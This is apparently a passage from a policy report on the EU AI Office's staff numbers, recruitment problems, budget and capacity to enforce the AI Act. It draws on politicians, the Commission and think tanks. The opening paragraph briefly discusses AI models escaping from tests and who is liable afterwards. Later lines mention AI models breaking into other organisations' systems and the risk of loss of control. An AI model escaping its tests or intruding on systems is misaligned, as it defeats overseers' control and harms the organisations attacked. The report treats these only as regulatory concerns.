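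Síkela's answer is weakest for models that escape from tests. Gori told Soares that under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. A developer would say roughly the same after an escape. Van Sparrentak proposes a liability law that covers testing, which could make the developer pay damages even if the courts decided that the AI Act did not apply.

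## Does the AI Office have the staff, money and expertise that Benifei asks for?

The AI Office has more staff and scientific expertise than it had two years ago, but probably not enough for the work it now has to do. In September 2026 Benifei called on the Commission to give the Office money, experts and political support, but he has not publicly said how many staff or how large a budget it needs. The figures in this debate come from the Commission, other politicians and outside groups.

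His earlier requests were mostly for results. In autumn 2024 he wanted the Office to finish its guidelines on banned practices and deliver the Code of Practice. The Commission had at least 30 guidelines, codes and other texts to produce, according to IAPP's *Scrutiny continues as the AI Act reaches implementation*. When the Code appeared in July 2025, he and McNamara welcomed it as a "first level of protection" but worried about how it would be implemented, Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reported.

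### How many people work there?

In May 2024 the Commission announced that the Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work on 16 June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The Office took about two years to reach that size. Eunews (2024) reported that Thierry Breton, then the internal market commissioner, promised that the Office would give the Commission "the necessary expertise" to lead the Act's implementation.

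Several people have published counts since then. Axel Voss gave an early one in his opinion piece *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024), and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives another from autumn 2025. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave figures in a written reply to Parliament, covered in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*. A Commission official gave Soares (2026) the most detailed breakdown, reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

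| Date | Whole Office | Staff on safety or enforcement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 on implementing the AI Act | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | No figure | Transformer |
| 2026, before August | More than 140 | Over 40 in the AI safety unit | Agence Europe |
| July 2026 | 145 | 38 in AI safety, 34 in regulation and compliance | Soares |

The Office also missed a more recent target. In autumn 2025 it planned to recruit 35 more people by the end of the year, which would have brought its staff to about 160.

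The size of the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit matters more to Benifei's argument about supervising models than the size of the whole Office. The two units together had 72 people in July 2026, about half the Office's total.

Some reports give a much lower number. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted only the unit that evaluates models. Chloé Touzet, policy lead at SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for active enforcement, told Soares that about 35 people work on enforcement. That is probably too low, because lawyers in the compliance unit also help investigate companies and prepare sanctions. But 72 is too high for model supervision alone, because those lawyers also work on the rest of the Act.

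### More systems to supervise

The AI omnibus gave the Office a second large job, supervising certain AI systems in addition to models. The Commission expected a "significant increase" in the number of systems the Office would supervise, according to the financial statement attached to its November 2025 proposal, which the Council of the EU published.

The Commission lists many new tasks for the Office. The Office would have to inspect documentation, data sets and sometimes source code, supervise tests in real-world conditions, deal with serious incidents and complaints, and impose penalties. The proposal also made it responsible for the independent checks that some high-risk systems need before they can go on sale, although it could pass this work to a specialist body at the provider's expense. From 2028 it would also run an EU-level "sandbox", where companies can test new systems under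 supervision.

National authorities keep responsibility for some AI systems that would otherwise go to the Office, including those of border control authorities and financial institutions, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

The Commission argued that companies would deal with one regulator instead of many, and that national authorities were struggling to find specialists. Both points are reasonable, but giving the work to the AI Office shifts the staffing problem from the member states to a body that was also struggling to hire.

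The Commission estimated that the new work would take 53 full-time posts. It could fill only 15 by moving people within the Office, because staff there were already "fully allocated" to implementing the Act. The other 38 would be new posts, all for external staff, such as people on temporary contracts or on loan from national governments. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, had reported a plan to hire 53 people, but that figure includes the 15 who would move within the Office.

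When enforcement began, ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story of 31 July, reported that the EU was "now expanding" the Office by 38 people. That wording made the expansion sound further along than it was. Soares had noted a day earlier that these posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

That summer the Commission also advertised about 40 contract jobs in the two enforcement units, with a deadline of 8 September. According to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the recruits would start during 2027, again if the budget allowed. These are probably the same posts as the 38, since the numbers are close, both sets are for external staff who will work on enforcement, and both depend on the same budget. The Commission does not make the connection in the call, but adding the two figures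 would probably count the same people twice.

If the Commission fills all the posts, the two units will have roughly 110 people. However, the Commission planned 38 new staff for work that it thought needed 53, so the other 15 have to come from people who already had full-time jobs at the Office. The expansion therefore does not clearly give the Office more capacity to supervise models, and could leave it with less.

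The timing helps a little, because the rules for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027. People who arrive earlier that year could spend their first months on general-purpose models. The job descriptions allow this, since they include evaluating both those models and systems.

But some of the new work has already begun. Since August 2026 people have been able to send the Office complaints about the AI systems it supervises, and the European Commission has opened separate channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models. Staff have to read all of these submissions. In November the Commission was still drafting the procedural rules for cases about AI systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) recommended that month that outsiders who give the Commission information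 be better protected.

### What happened to Parliament's resource clause?

In its amendments to the omnibus, Parliament called for the Office to have "adequate human, financial and technical resources" and enough staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies. It also wanted the Office to promote innovation and competitiveness while enforcing the law, which would probably have added to its workload. Members adopted the whole package by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

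It is unclear whether the resource clause was still in the law when negotiations with the governments ended in May 2026. Parliament then passed the negotiated law by 423 votes to 57, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

The clause would have had a limited effect even if the governments had accepted it in full. Parliament wrote that it applied "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the Office would still have needed the annual budget to fund its posts. Members could have quoted the clause when the Commission asked for too little.

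### Why has hiring been slow?

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to recruitment, and Benifei made the same point in April 2026. According to Transformer, the Office's job postings in autumn 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, with very little tax. Technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures. McNamara told Transformer that the Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector, but "they don't compete" with what AI experts can earn. András Baneth, an EU staffing consultant, said rigid pay scales left little room to improve an offer.

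The hiring procedure makes this worse. Applicants for the contract jobs had to fill in the Office's own form and register in the database of the EU's central recruitment office. The Commission keeps the forms until a post becomes vacant, then may invite the best matches to a test, an interview or both, without promising anyone a job. The first contract lasts a year and can be extended to a total of six years. Risto Uuk told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited.

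Recruits must also be EU citizens. Baneth doubted that there was a fixed quota by country but thought there was an unspoken political wish for a mix of nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said the pool of European AI talent was "very small". Many of these people move to the United States for better pay or prefer cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels.

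The Office's main public-sector competitor for staff is the UK's AI Security Institute in London, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI. It had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It can pay more than usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government had set it up to work like "great startups within government". At least two of the Office's staff moved to the Institute in 2025.

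The Office has still hired some strong people. Jan Brauner, the first member of its safety unit, came from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the UK institute. In 2024 the Commission recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds. Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity expertise is useful after a summer in which AI models broke into other organisations' systems.

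Senior posts took much longer to fill. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce an appointment until the end of July 2026, about 19 months later. It chose Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety, verification and control of AI systems. The Office therefore oversaw the drafting of the Code of Practice and prepared for enforcement without an adviser to guide its scientific work. In autumn 2025 it also had no head of its safety unit.

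The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* argues that the Office needs people with experience of the leading AI companies at every level, from scientific advisers to policy officers. The UK institute prioritised hiring such people, and within three months of its founding its recruits had more than 50 years of combined experience in those companies. By the Commission's account, Abate has spent his career in universities and a research institute. His subject is close to what the Office needs, but he lacks experience of training a frontier model.

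The latest job advertisement is encouraging on this point, though the Commission still has to persuade suitable people to apply. The Commission asked for people who can test models for dangerous capabilities, study their inner workings, protect their weights from theft and analyse the chips they run on. De Biase (2026), in *L’AI Office si rafforza*, thought these profiles suggested that the Commission wanted to investigate the problems in depth and not just check formal compliance.

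### How much money does the Office have?

The available budget figures are incomplete. Transformer, using numbers from the Centre for Future Generations, put the Office's funding at €46.5 million (about $55 million) in autumn 2025. The UK institute began in 2023 with £100 million (about $135 million). The comparison is rough because Transformer does not give the years the €46.5 million covers. The two bodies also do different work, since the Office both promotes and supervises AI, and the institute has no law to enforce.

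The cost of the omnibus work is clearer. In its proposal, the Commission budgeted €4.1 million for 2026, €7.7 million for 2027 and €8.2 million after that. Most of the 2027 money was to come from the Digital Europe Programme's AI budget. The Commission planned to pay for supervision partly with money meant to support AI in Europe, a trade-off that is easier to make when one department does both.

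### How many staff would be enough?

Voss wanted more than 200 people in the two enforcement units by the end of 2025. He based this on Virkkunen's promise of 200 staff by then for the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, and on the UK institute, which already had more than 150 people for advanced AI alone. Seven months after his deadline, the two units had little more than a third of the staff he had asked for.

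His comparison with the Digital Services Act team is better because that team also investigates and fines large technology companies. The UK institute does much of its own testing, whereas under the AI Act companies must evaluate their own models and the Office checks their work. That may take fewer researchers, but it will take more lawyers. Voss did not estimate how many people it takes to evaluate a model or investigate a company, so his figure of 200 is better read as an ambition than a calculation.

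Lawfare reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, but does not explain how Pour Demain arrived at the number. Comparing this target with Voss's understates how demanding it is, because it covers only work on models. To meet it, the Office would need to more than double the staff of the two units and have all of them work on models.

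The Commission has defended the Office's capacity without adopting either target. Piotr Müller, a Polish conservative member of Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical means to enforce its rules after the news about Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. Virkkunen replied with the staff figures and pointed out that requests for information would become mandatory in August. The EU's cybersecurity agency also helps DG CNECT, and the Office can call on its scientific panel. This support helps, but the Commission said in November 2025 that the Office's staff had no time to spare, which is hard to reconcile with the Office having enough staff.

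Touzet would rather the Office make better use of the people it has. She told Soares that it should focus on the few companies that develop the most capable models and start with areas such as cyber risks, without waiting for a major incident. SaferAI and other groups had just urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Touzet thought the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years.

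The Office started with a broader approach than that, sending its first requests for information to more than 30 companies, nearly one for every person in the safety unit. One argument for this came from Lawfare, which had suggested asking every company that signed the Code of Practice to show how it was keeping its commitments, so that the Office would find gaps before they became normal practice. The Office can combine the two approaches by sending written questions to many companies and reserving its evaluations, which need scarce specialists, for the leading developers.

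However, concentrating on a few companies does not much narrow the expertise the Office needs. Touzet also warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because there had been no visible "warning shot". The Office would need people who understand several different dangers for each leading developer, and a unit of 38 cannot have many experts on each danger.
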